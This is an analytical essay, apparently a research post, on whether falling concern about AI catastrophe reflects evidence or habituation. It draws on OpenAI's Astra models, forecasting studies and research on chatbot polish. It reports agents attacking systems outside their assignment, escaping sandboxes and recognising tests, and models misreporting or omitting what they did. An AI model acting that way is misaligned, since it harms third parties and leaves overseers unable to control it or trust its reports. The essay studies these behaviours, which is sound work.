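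On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. In the same post, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated two days later.

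OpenAI kept part of its promise. It declared the threshold met even though the announcement was bound to bring scrutiny, and it didn't redefine Critical to exclude Astra. A company that had simply got used to powerful hacking tools might have decided that Astra hadn't broken into enough systems to count as "many". The declaration also led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release.

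Whether OpenAI kept the promise to halt depends on how one reads the sentence. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped by 7 August until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, but some continued. On a looser reading, the stricter controls were that standard, and OpenAI paused everything that fell short of them. The looser reading isn't absurd, because the framework never explained how detailed the specification had to be. The 7 August finding was also only that Critical couldn't be ruled out, not that Astra had reached it, although under the framework even models forecast to reach Critical needed extra safeguards.

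OpenAI also expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, the company wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and that it would revise the framework. So it had to decide how much protection a Critical model needed when it already had the model and knew roughly what its safeguards could do.

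The main weakness in the episode is that OpenAI hadn't published a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can say whether it was 80%, 90% or 99%. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, a big improvement on the 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models faced very hard hacking tasks and could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But if Astra can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes it as already highly aware of being evaluated.

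### The release that a standard stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about the work it had done. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose its actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original report didn't name.

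OpenAI gave up a product on the eve of its developer conference, during a close race with Anthropic. This is some of the best available evidence that a standard at an AI company can still stop a product. The team in the 5% example would have raised its limit and released the model. Publicity may have influenced OpenAI's decision, since the company was already being criticized for its agents' break-ins, but that doesn't mean the standard had no effect.

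Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI had written down its standard before the results arrived. Neither fault that Jain named is a capability threshold like those the Preparedness Framework defines for cybersecurity, and OpenAI didn't publish a score that 6.1 needed to reach. If OpenAI simply compared 6.1 with the previous model, that is a clear rule, but it can let the standard fall gradually. If each model were only slightly worse than the last, a company that tolerates slight declines would never stop a release.

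Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped 6.1. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, when describing its work, GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back 6.1.

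Perhaps 6.2 omits far less than 6.1 did and easily meets the same standard, or perhaps OpenAI lowered the standard after two months without a new flagship model. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing all three models' scores on the same test, along with the scores it required in September and in November.

OpenAI has since made its process more formal. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and from there to the public. This tightens the rules because reviews now cover earlier stages, but the post is vaguer about who decides. It says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, "may" review these judgements. Under the 2025 framework, the committee was responsible for assessing the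 safeguards for each covered release.

### The case for revising early thresholds

Developers can argue that they knew too little when they wrote their first thresholds and would have been foolish to keep them. In 2023, OpenAI itself called its risk levels speculative and promised to refine them. Keeping its 2023 definition of Critical would also have delayed the alarm. Under the first clause, a model that could break into nearly every hospital and power company in the world wouldn't have been Critical if it failed against one obscure program. Even GPT-6.2 Astra probably wouldn't meet that clause, because according to Infobae it didn't solve the fifteen hardest challenges in one outside firm's tests.

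Treating every revision as a betrayal also does harm, because a company that expects to be shamed for changing a threshold will write vaguer ones, or none. This would matter outside the companies too, because according to GovAI, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

If a company set its thresholds without knowing enough, some should turn out to be too strict and others too lax. Suppose it revises eight independent thresholds, each equally likely to need loosening or tightening. The chance that all eight need loosening is 1 in 256. The true figure would be higher, because real revisions aren't independent and a cautious company might have made its first thresholds strict on purpose. But a long run of changes that suit the company would still need an explanation.

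OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework tightened some safety commitments and loosened others. It made the Critical threshold easier to reach in cybersecurity and added safeguards against models that misbehave inside the company. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm. It also gave lower priority to the safety drills it had planned to hold at least yearly, preferring continuous testing of its safeguards. In 2023, OpenAI had promised independent audits of its evaluations, at a frequency its advisory group would set. In 2025, it promised outside evaluations only when it judged that a release needed deeper testing and when they were "available and feasible".

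The ignorance defence is convincing for the change to the definition of Critical, because nobody knew in 2023 how AI hacking would develop. It is weak for the exclusion of insiders from Anthropic's security standard, because companies have long known that employees can be dishonest. An observer should ask what the developer knew when it made the change that it couldn't have known when it wrote the original.

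### Applying the old rule to the new facts

A developer can make revisions much easier to judge by applying the old criterion to the new facts and publishing that reading next to the new one. Here is how it might look for the two Astra models that OpenAI released:

| Question | Under the 2023 text | Under the 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Do the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited make it Critical? | Not under the clause on "all software projects", though it is at least High | Yes |
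| Can OpenAI keep developing it? | Yes if it is High after safeguards; no if it is still Critical | Only after specifying safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| When can OpenAI release it? | When the model scores medium or below with its safeguards on | When leadership judges that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| What does GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to speed up AI research require? | Probably High for "model autonomy", so the same limit on release | High for "self-improvement"; the only specific requirement listed is strong security |

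The newer text is stricter in the first row and more permissive in the last two. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold for self-improvement. Under the 2023 text, it would probably have needed safeguards that brought this risk down to medium. OpenAI did take precautions that the 2025 table didn't list, including a central system that monitors the model's tasks and can stop them. These might have satisfied the old rule too.

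The third row can't be filled in from public information. OpenAI has dropped its 2023 method, which repeated the capability tests on the safeguarded model, and now considers that method flawed. It may well be right, because a model can refuse every question in a test and still help a determined attacker who finds a way around the refusals. But running the old test on Astra would have shown whether the change of method also changed the result.

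If the old and new rules lead to the same decision, the revision did no harm in that case. If the old rule would have stopped a release that the new one allows, whether the revision did harm depends on the reason for it. A finding that the test doesn't measure the danger is a reason to think the old rule gave a false alarm. Pressure from close competitors may be a good reason to go ahead anyway, but the company should then admit that the old criteria for alarm are still met.

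OpenAI once had a similar rule for its own staff. In 2023, anyone on its preparedness team who proposed a change to the framework had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The company could easily have published those summaries. It could also ask outsiders to draft the revised threshold before they see the latest model's scores, so that they can't fit the threshold to the results.

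The campaigner who wanted two safe years, and now wants five, should also publish the results under both criteria. She should be less worried by now under her 2024 criterion, but not under the new one. She has a good reason for the change if she has learned that the models of 2024 were too weak to help with a mass killing, because two years without one were then less reassuring than she expected. In that case, she should write down which models would be strong enough for a safe year to count.

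## Do beliefs respond to the things that make catastrophe more likely?

The campaigner's revised rule depends on how capable models are, which is more informative than how many years have passed. Capability is a diagnostic variable, a measurable quantity whose value changes the probability of catastrophe. If people's concern follows the danger, it should change when such variables change unexpectedly and stay much the same when only the date has changed.

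Elapsed time, familiarity and the volume of news are poor proxies for the factors that make catastrophe more likely. A year without incidents is weak evidence of safety, but the passage of time doesn't itself make a model safer. An engineer who works with a model every day learns how it behaves on her own tasks, but her growing comfort with it isn't evidence that the model is safe. News coverage can shrink because journalists have tired of the subject.

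An observer can therefore look at periods when the diagnostic variables hardly changed. Suppose that between March and June nobody released an important model, published a notable test result or reported a serious incident. If the engineer's estimate fell as much in those months as in any others, she was probably responding to the passage of time.

### Four groups of variables

| Group | Example of a measurement | Change that should raise concern |
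|---|---|---|
| What systems can do | Length of task a model can finish without help | Longer tasks |
| What they tend to do unasked | Share of test runs in which a model attacks something outside its assignment | A larger share |
| How well safeguards hold | Share of harmful actions that a monitor misses | A larger share |
| How many systems run, and with what access | Tasks done by agents that can move money or change software | More tasks |

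For harm that an AI agent causes without being asked, the four roughly multiply:

serious acts = number of tasks × chance the agent tries something harmful × chance it is able to do it × chance the safeguards fail

Suppose AI agents with access to sensitive systems do a million tasks a day. They attempt something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, they are capable of carrying it out 20% of the time, and safeguards fail to stop them 5% of the time. That gives 0.1 seriously harmful acts a day, or one every ten days. A year later, a new model attempts harm half as often, but it is capable of carrying it out 60% of the time and does four million tasks a day. If safeguards still fail 5% of the time, the rate is 0.6 a day. Someone who tracked only how often the model attempts harm would have become less worried, even though harmful acts had become six times as frequent.

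OpenAI treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate pathways to severe cyber harm. For misuse, the calculation uses the number of people attempting an attack instead of the model's own tendency to attempt one. The factors also affect one another, since a more capable model may be better at getting around safeguards.

### No catastrophe to check the variables against

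No AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody has shown that the length of task a model can finish, or any other variable, predicts one. Doctors know that high blood pressure is dangerous because they have followed large numbers of people and counted the heart attacks, and nobody can do the same for AI catastrophe.

Researchers instead use causal models, such as the multiplication above. They can check single steps, such as whether a monitor catches the actions it should, without waiting for the whole chain to happen. They can also study intermediate outcomes, which are harms serious enough to matter and common enough to count. If the AI models that exceed their instructions most often in tests also break into the most systems outside tests, the tests are measuring something useful.

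Both substitutes have limits. A causal model can leave out the step that turns out to matter, and a test that predicts which agents will delete a customer's files may not predict which would help disable a power grid.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probability isn't always the best way to express it. For example, if a die has a star on one side and might have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. If you then learn that two of the doubtful sides are blank, the upper figure falls to 2/6 and the lower one stays at 1/6. The engineer's concern could reasonably fall in the same way because she has ruled out some of the worst possibilities, in which case she should be able to name them.

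### Tendencies or safeguards?

People disagree about which variables deserve the most weight because no catastrophe can settle the matter. Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, emphasize a system's tendencies. They reason that a capable enough system with harmful aims would find a way past its safeguards, so a system that doesn't try is safer. OpenAI also calls model alignment "the primary lever" for prevention in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra.

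In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the main defences against misuse must lie downstream of the model, in the systems that an attacker has to get through. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, but email filters, secure browsers and staff training can still stop the fraud. They would judge the danger by the balance between attack and defence in each field, and by how quickly people adopt new AI applications for consequential work.

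They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the question. On this view, concern could reasonably fall because banks and power companies had improved their security, even if the models behaved no better.

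Both sides could cite evidence from 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that a system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with consequential ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted them with consequential work. On the other side, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. That suggests strong defences still work, although OpenAI reported that Astra had gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

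The case for downstream defences seems strong against human attackers but weaker against AI agents that already work inside those defences. An observer can test for habituation without settling this argument, by finding out which variables a person considers important and checking whether the person's concern changes when those variables do.

### Asking people what would change their minds

The most direct method is to ask for conditional forecasts, meaning the probability someone would give to one event if another happened. The engineer might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% now, and at 30% if an AI agent copies itself to outside servers and evades shutdown by 2028. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of such an escape, her estimate for the case where it doesn't happen must be 5%, because the two estimates, weighted by the likelihood of each case, must average to 10%.

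Value of information measures how much the answer to a question would be expected to change someone's belief. It counts both the size of the change and the chance of it:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Here U is the catastrophe, C is the event, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give the highest possible value, so researchers often report the result as a percentage of that maximum. The engineer's question scores about 14%. If she thought the event only 1% likely but would still put the catastrophe at 30% after it, the question would score about 0.5%, because she would almost certainly learn nothing from it.

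*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, used this method. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) for about an hour each. The interviewees named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters rated them all quickly, then spent longer on a shortlist. Eleven experts who were more worried each rated a random part of the shortlist.

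On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%. Some of their ratings were:

| Event | Superforecasters: % of maximum information | Superforecasters: estimate multiplied by | Experts: % of maximum information | Experts: estimate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems block many people from voting, money, travel or the internet | 3.55 | 13.4 | 1.26 | 1.9 |
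| By 2030, experts or developers find that a leading AI system was deceptive in a costly incident | 0.98 | 3.2 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive system after it seeks power | 1.59 | 2.4 | 3.00 | 1.4 |
| By 2070, no highly capable and aligned AI exists | 0.37 | 0.8 | 14.71 | 1.5 |

The last row shows that people can interpret the same event differently. The experts would take a lack of aligned AI in 2070 to mean that nobody had solved the problem. The superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built very capable AI.

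These figures depend heavily on a few people's answers. Most of the 3.55% comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%. Only four to six experts rated each question, and none of the differences between questions' average information scores was statistically significant. The table is therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to what should worry people.

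McCaslin and colleagues also compared the questions from their interviews with the most popular AI questions on forecasting sites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. A well-known bet on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 scored only 0.27% of the maximum. If a sceptic doesn't react when AI passes a famous milestone, that is therefore poor evidence of habituation, because they may never have thought it mattered.

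Seven of the superforecasters later considered four of the most informative events together. If all four happened, their average estimate would rise about elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall to about 30% of its current level. So someone who would cut their estimate by 70% after decades without any of the four events can't justify a larger cut by citing a couple of years without them.

The interviews may have changed what people believed. Between July 2023 and the follow-up in early 2024, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%, while five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the news or thinking through scenarios caused the changes. Anyone using this method should include a comparison group that gives only an overall estimate.

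### When the thing that moves people is other people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a study in which eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants spent eight weeks looking for questions that would bring their views closer together. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

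One of the best questions was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. Sceptics would respond most to lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried participants would respond most to progress or failure in alignment research. Near-term economic effects and many advances in capability would move neither group much.

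Both groups also found it highly informative whether their peers changed their minds. That can be sensible, because a colleague may have seen evidence you haven't. But if everyone in an office becomes calmer because everyone else has, they can all lower their estimates without learning anything. When the engineer says her colleagues' calm reassured her, an observer should ask what the colleagues learned, and keep asking until someone names a diagnostic variable.

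The Forecasting Research Institute's public code repository, *adversarial-collab*, contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction conditional on four of the most informative events from the interviews. If one of those events happens, researchers can compare how much people change their forecasts with how much they said they would.

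These questions can still miss what matters to a particular person, because people break the problem into different parts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests applying your own probabilities to another person's breakdown of the problem. If the engineer divides the risk into hacking and biological weapons, and her manager divides it into accidents and sabotage, each can fill in the other's breakdown with their own probabilities. A large difference between the engineer's two totals would suggest that one breakdown leaves out something she cares about.

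### Watching what moves them

People can be wrong about what would change their minds, so an observer should also look at what has changed them. With enough dated estimates, the observer can run a regression:

change in credence = a + b₁ × capabilities + b₂ × tendencies + b₃ × safeguards + b₄ × deployment + c × news stories

Each of the four variables is a surprise, the new value minus the value the person expected, with bad surprises counted as positive. Surprises are the right measure because a calibrated person has already allowed for the changes she expected. Her b should be positive for each variable she considers important. The constant a, her change in concern in a quarter with no surprises and no news, should be close to zero. So should c, if the stories contain nothing the variables don't capture. If a is −3 points and every b is near zero, her concern is falling steadily regardless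 of how the variables change.

This regression needs far more data than one person can supply. Quarterly estimates over three years give only twelve changes from which to estimate six numbers. Capabilities, deployment and elapsed time have also risen together, so their effects are hard to separate. Asking about several hazards would help, since AI doesn't improve at hacking and biology at the same pace.

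Written scenarios avoid this problem because the observer decides what varies. Suppose staff at an AI company read about an agent that tried to leave its test environment. Half of them, chosen at random, read that it could reach only a dummy network, and the other half read that it could reach a hospital's network. In a second scenario, half read that this was the first such report that year, and half read that it was the fortieth and that the others involved unrelated systems. If average concern on a 100-point scale is two points higher with the hospital network than with the dummy one, but fifteen points lower for the fortieth report than for the first, repetition is affecting their concern much more than what the agent could reach. The observer could vary the agent's tone in the same way.

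This can be done in an afternoon, but people may respond differently to a real incident at their own company.

### Where the variables stood in 2026

By most measures, AI systems became much more capable. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

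That ceiling could mislead anyone whose concern follows the chart. If METR can't measure beyond 16 hours, the next model may look no more capable than the last even if it can do a week's work. Other tests have ceilings too. Irregular reported that on its individual challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. A successor can't score higher on either, so a flat score wouldn't be a reason to worry less.

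The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a longer test that simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in two of ten attempts and was only the second model to do so. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could easily be 5% or 50%. But two models have now finished a test that no model had finished before, and sceptics who want demonstrations should care about that kind of change.

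The evidence on models' tendencies conflicts. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, and better at resisting prompt injection. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* cites OpenAI figures showing that, on very hard or impossible tasks, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the assigned scope in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none.

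The UK AI Security Institute got a result in the opposite direction when it tested whether models would carry out unrequested attacks on targets outside their assignment. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The attacks were all simulated, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra were switched off, so 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often the released product would do this.

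These results can be consistent because the rate of completed attacks depends on how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it does. Suppose Sol tried in 35% of runs and succeeded in 18% of those, while Astra tried in 30% and succeeded in 97%. These made-up figures reproduce both results, with Astra slightly less inclined to attack than Sol. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation. The rate of attempts is needed to judge how well OpenAI trained the model. The rate of completed attacks, which rose in the institute's test, is more useful for estimating harm.

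Incident counts are less informative without the number of runs. In another evaluation, the institute identified 19 events in which agents went outside the boundary it had set. OpenAI reported that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. We can't tell whose models behaved worse without knowing how many runs each company's models had.

Deployment is hard to measure for a similar reason. The essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Neither figure measures how many systems could spend money or change software without approval, a number that would be more useful for judging the risk.

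### When concern falls as the variables worsen

Suppose the engineer wrote in January that she would judge the danger mainly by how often models complete attacks that nobody asked for, and put the probability of catastrophe at 20%. By October, the rate in the test she chose has risen from 6.3% to 29.2%, but her estimate has fallen to 12%. If the probability of a record like this is 0.5 for people who have mostly habituated and 0.1 for people who are mostly updating on evidence, the likelihood ratio is 5. An observer who began at even odds should now put the probability of habituation at about 83%.

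Her decline in concern could still be calibrated if another variable improved enough. The rate of completed attacks rose 4.6-fold, but if her company's monitoring used to miss 5% of such attacks and now misses 0.5%, the number that get through should fall by more than half, as long as the number of tasks hasn't grown. She would need evidence about the monitoring as good as the evidence about the attacks, such as an outside test with determined attackers. It would also help if she had listed safeguards in January, because almost anyone can find one improvement among four groups of variables.

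If she had predicted a rate of 50%, she could reasonably lower her estimate after seeing 29.2%, even though the danger in that test had grown. An observer therefore needs to know her prediction as well as her choice of variable.

A small response to one variable isn't suspicious. Even the best questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies typically resolved only a modest part of anyone's uncertainty, so a calibrated person might barely change their estimate after one bad result. The eight-point fall still needs an explanation, because a variable that weak can't account for it.

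The same check applies to people whose concern rises while their chosen variables improve. Suppose a researcher said in January that he would worry less if models stayed within their assigned scope, then became more worried after reading that Astra never left its scope in OpenAI's test. He could reasonably reply that the model may have recognised the test, or that the institute's result was worse. But if he no longer trusts the variable he chose, he should name another whose improvement he would trust.

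## Is concern falling because systems sound better?

Most people judge an AI system by talking to it, not by reading its safety tests. In February 2023, such conversations could be alarming. Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. He wrote in *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (The Irish Times, 2023) that the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, then declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It also threatened other early testers. Within days, Microsoft and its partner OpenAI were trying to reassure the public (Mollman, 2023).

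Sydney couldn't carry out its fantasies because it could only search the web and write text in a chat window. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 could do real damage, but they sounded much less frightening than Sydney because they came from a generation of models that usually talk like a helpful colleague.

Concern might also fall because of conversational polish, which is how fluent, polite and composed a system sounds, as distinct from what it can do or tends to do. If polish alone makes people calmer, they haven't learned that the danger is smaller. They haven't habituated either, because habituation takes repetition, and someone who had ignored AI since 2023 might relax during a first conversation with a 2026 model.

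People alarmed by Sydney were reacting to more than its tone. The chatbot had already rattled users before the Bing launch, according to Fortune (2023). The episode was therefore some evidence of how willing a large company was to release a system it couldn't control, but almost no evidence of what AI could do.

### How training changes a model's manner

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. At this stage, the model can continue an insult as readily as an apology. Post-training then gives it a tone and a persona, and trains it to refuse some requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training that aims to give the assistant the values in the company's written constitution for Claude. Anthropic also uses crowd workers, who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones.

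In one common method, the model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model learns to score answers so that the scores predict what people prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the first model to write answers that score higher. If people prefer courteous answers, the model becomes more courteous. The formula doesn't measure how much harm the model could do. The developer can separately make the model more capable, such as by rewarding it for writing programs that work. Tone and capability can therefore improve together without either causing the other.

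Users can learn little about a model's capability from its refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's two current top models are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. If a member of the public asks Fable to write a program that exploits a security flaw, a filter blocks the request and an older model replies instead. Vetted organisations can use Mythos, which found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws in a test described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable's refusals therefore come from the filter and aren't evidence that the underlying model is bad at hacking. The filter does reduce the danger, but only as long as attackers can't get around it.

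Polish can also hide a model's uncertainty, so an answer that sounds better can be less informative than a hesitant one. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Why fluent speech can feel safe

People tend to judge things that are hard to process as riskier. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky* (Song and Schwarz, 2009) found that people rated supposed food additives as more harmful when their names were hard to pronounce. The analysis suggested that a difficult name made an additive seem new, which made it seem harmful. In the paper's third study, people expected amusement-park rides with difficult names to be more exciting, but also more likely to make them sick.

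The psychologist Paul Slovic's work on the affect heuristic suggests another explanation. People consult their feelings about a thing when they judge its risks, so if they like it, they tend to think its risks are low and its benefits high. That doesn't fit the ride results very well, because a name that people disliked should have made a ride seem less exciting. King (2011) ran three further studies to re-examine whether feelings contribute to the effect of fluency.

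Both explanations predict that people will find a polished chatbot less dangerous. If polish works by making the chatbot seem familiar, they should also find it less remarkable, whereas if it works by making the chatbot likeable, they should find it more useful. Under either explanation, a finding about the names of food additives is weak evidence about how people judge the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which they have heard argued about for years.

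### What experiments with chatbots have found

Recent experiments on a chatbot's manner found small and mixed effects. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested eight versions of a chatbot that differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. People perceived 0.41 points less risk when the chatbot reasoned rationally than when it reasoned emotionally. But the three features explained only about 3% of the differences in perceived risk, and trust didn't differ significantly between the eight versions. Rational reasoning also didn't reassure people when the chatbot was pessimistic. They perceived the most risk with that combination, and the least when the chatbot was rational and optimistic.

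Some human-sounding behaviour puts people off. *CompanionSim* (2026) examined how Americans rated chatbots for likability, humanlikeness, emotional trust and trust based on perceived reliability. All four ratings fell when a chatbot made claims about its relationship with the user. Sydney's declaration of love is an extreme example of such a claim. These results suggest that removing such claims would make a chatbot more trusted even if nothing else about it changed. Frequent users of AI gave higher ratings on all four scales, perhaps because use made them more trusting or because people who trust AI use it more.

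Trust in automation rose after people used the chatbot in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026). The researchers partly attributed this to the chatbot seeming human, but it had also worked well, and comparing the same people before and after can't separate the two effects. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which an AI's warmth influenced trust more than its competence did, and made people more inclined to accept its answer when they were very uncertain. The last finding matters most here because almost everyone is uncertain about AI catastrophe.

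Asking people whether a chatbot's warmth affected them isn't a reliable test. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined when people check a chatbot's answers, and only seven participants mentioned warmth in their explanations. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against, including one who complained that the chatbot was cheerful and often wrong. The others may not have cared about warmth, or may not have noticed its effect on them.

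No published experiment appears to have tested whether a more polished chatbot makes people less concerned about catastrophe. Researchers usually ask about trust and the quality of the conversation. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), for example, each participant had 18 exchanges with chatbots that varied in warmth, competence or empathy. Participants rated them on nine scales, including trust, usefulness and frustration, but not danger. Trust ratings can't stand in for a measure of concern, because a person can trust a chatbot's advice on American history and still fear what later systems might do.

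Public opinion trends also count against a large effect. Chatbots became far more polished between 2023 and 2026, but the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both years. Polish could still have offset bad news that would otherwise have raised concern. It might also affect specialists more than the public, because specialists spend much more time talking to these systems.

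### What polish can tell an observer

It is sometimes reasonable to be reassured by polish. Sydney broke rules its developers had set, and a system that follows instructions reliably is easier to direct. If a company can stop its chatbot from threatening users, it has at least some control over what the chatbot does. The company deserves credit for that, but how much depends on how often badly controlled systems also sound composed.

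Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has poor control over its model. In 2023, she might have expected 95% of well-controlled models and 60% of poorly controlled ones to sound composed. By 2026, nearly every developer knows how to make a model sound composed, so she might raise those figures to 99% and 97%.

| Year | Ratio for a composed manner | Credence in poor control afterwards |
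|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63 | 13.6% |
| 2026 | 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98 | 19.7% |

On these made-up figures, a calm manner was moderately good evidence in 2023 and is almost no evidence now. Someone could have been right to worry a little less when chatbots stopped making threats, but each later, smoother model should have reassured them less.

A model's speech is also easier to control than its actions. Every conversation gives a developer text that a person can grade in a minute, whereas an agent might take one dangerous step during a task that lasts days. A model that is easy to direct is also easy for malicious people to direct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards. The model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious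 requests least often.

### Better behaviour, or better recognition of tests?

Models have improved in what they do as well as in how they talk. Anthropic tested several of them in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives figures for how often some of the same models acted on a belief that they were in a test:

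| Model | Used something outside the sandbox | Acted on a belief that it was in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

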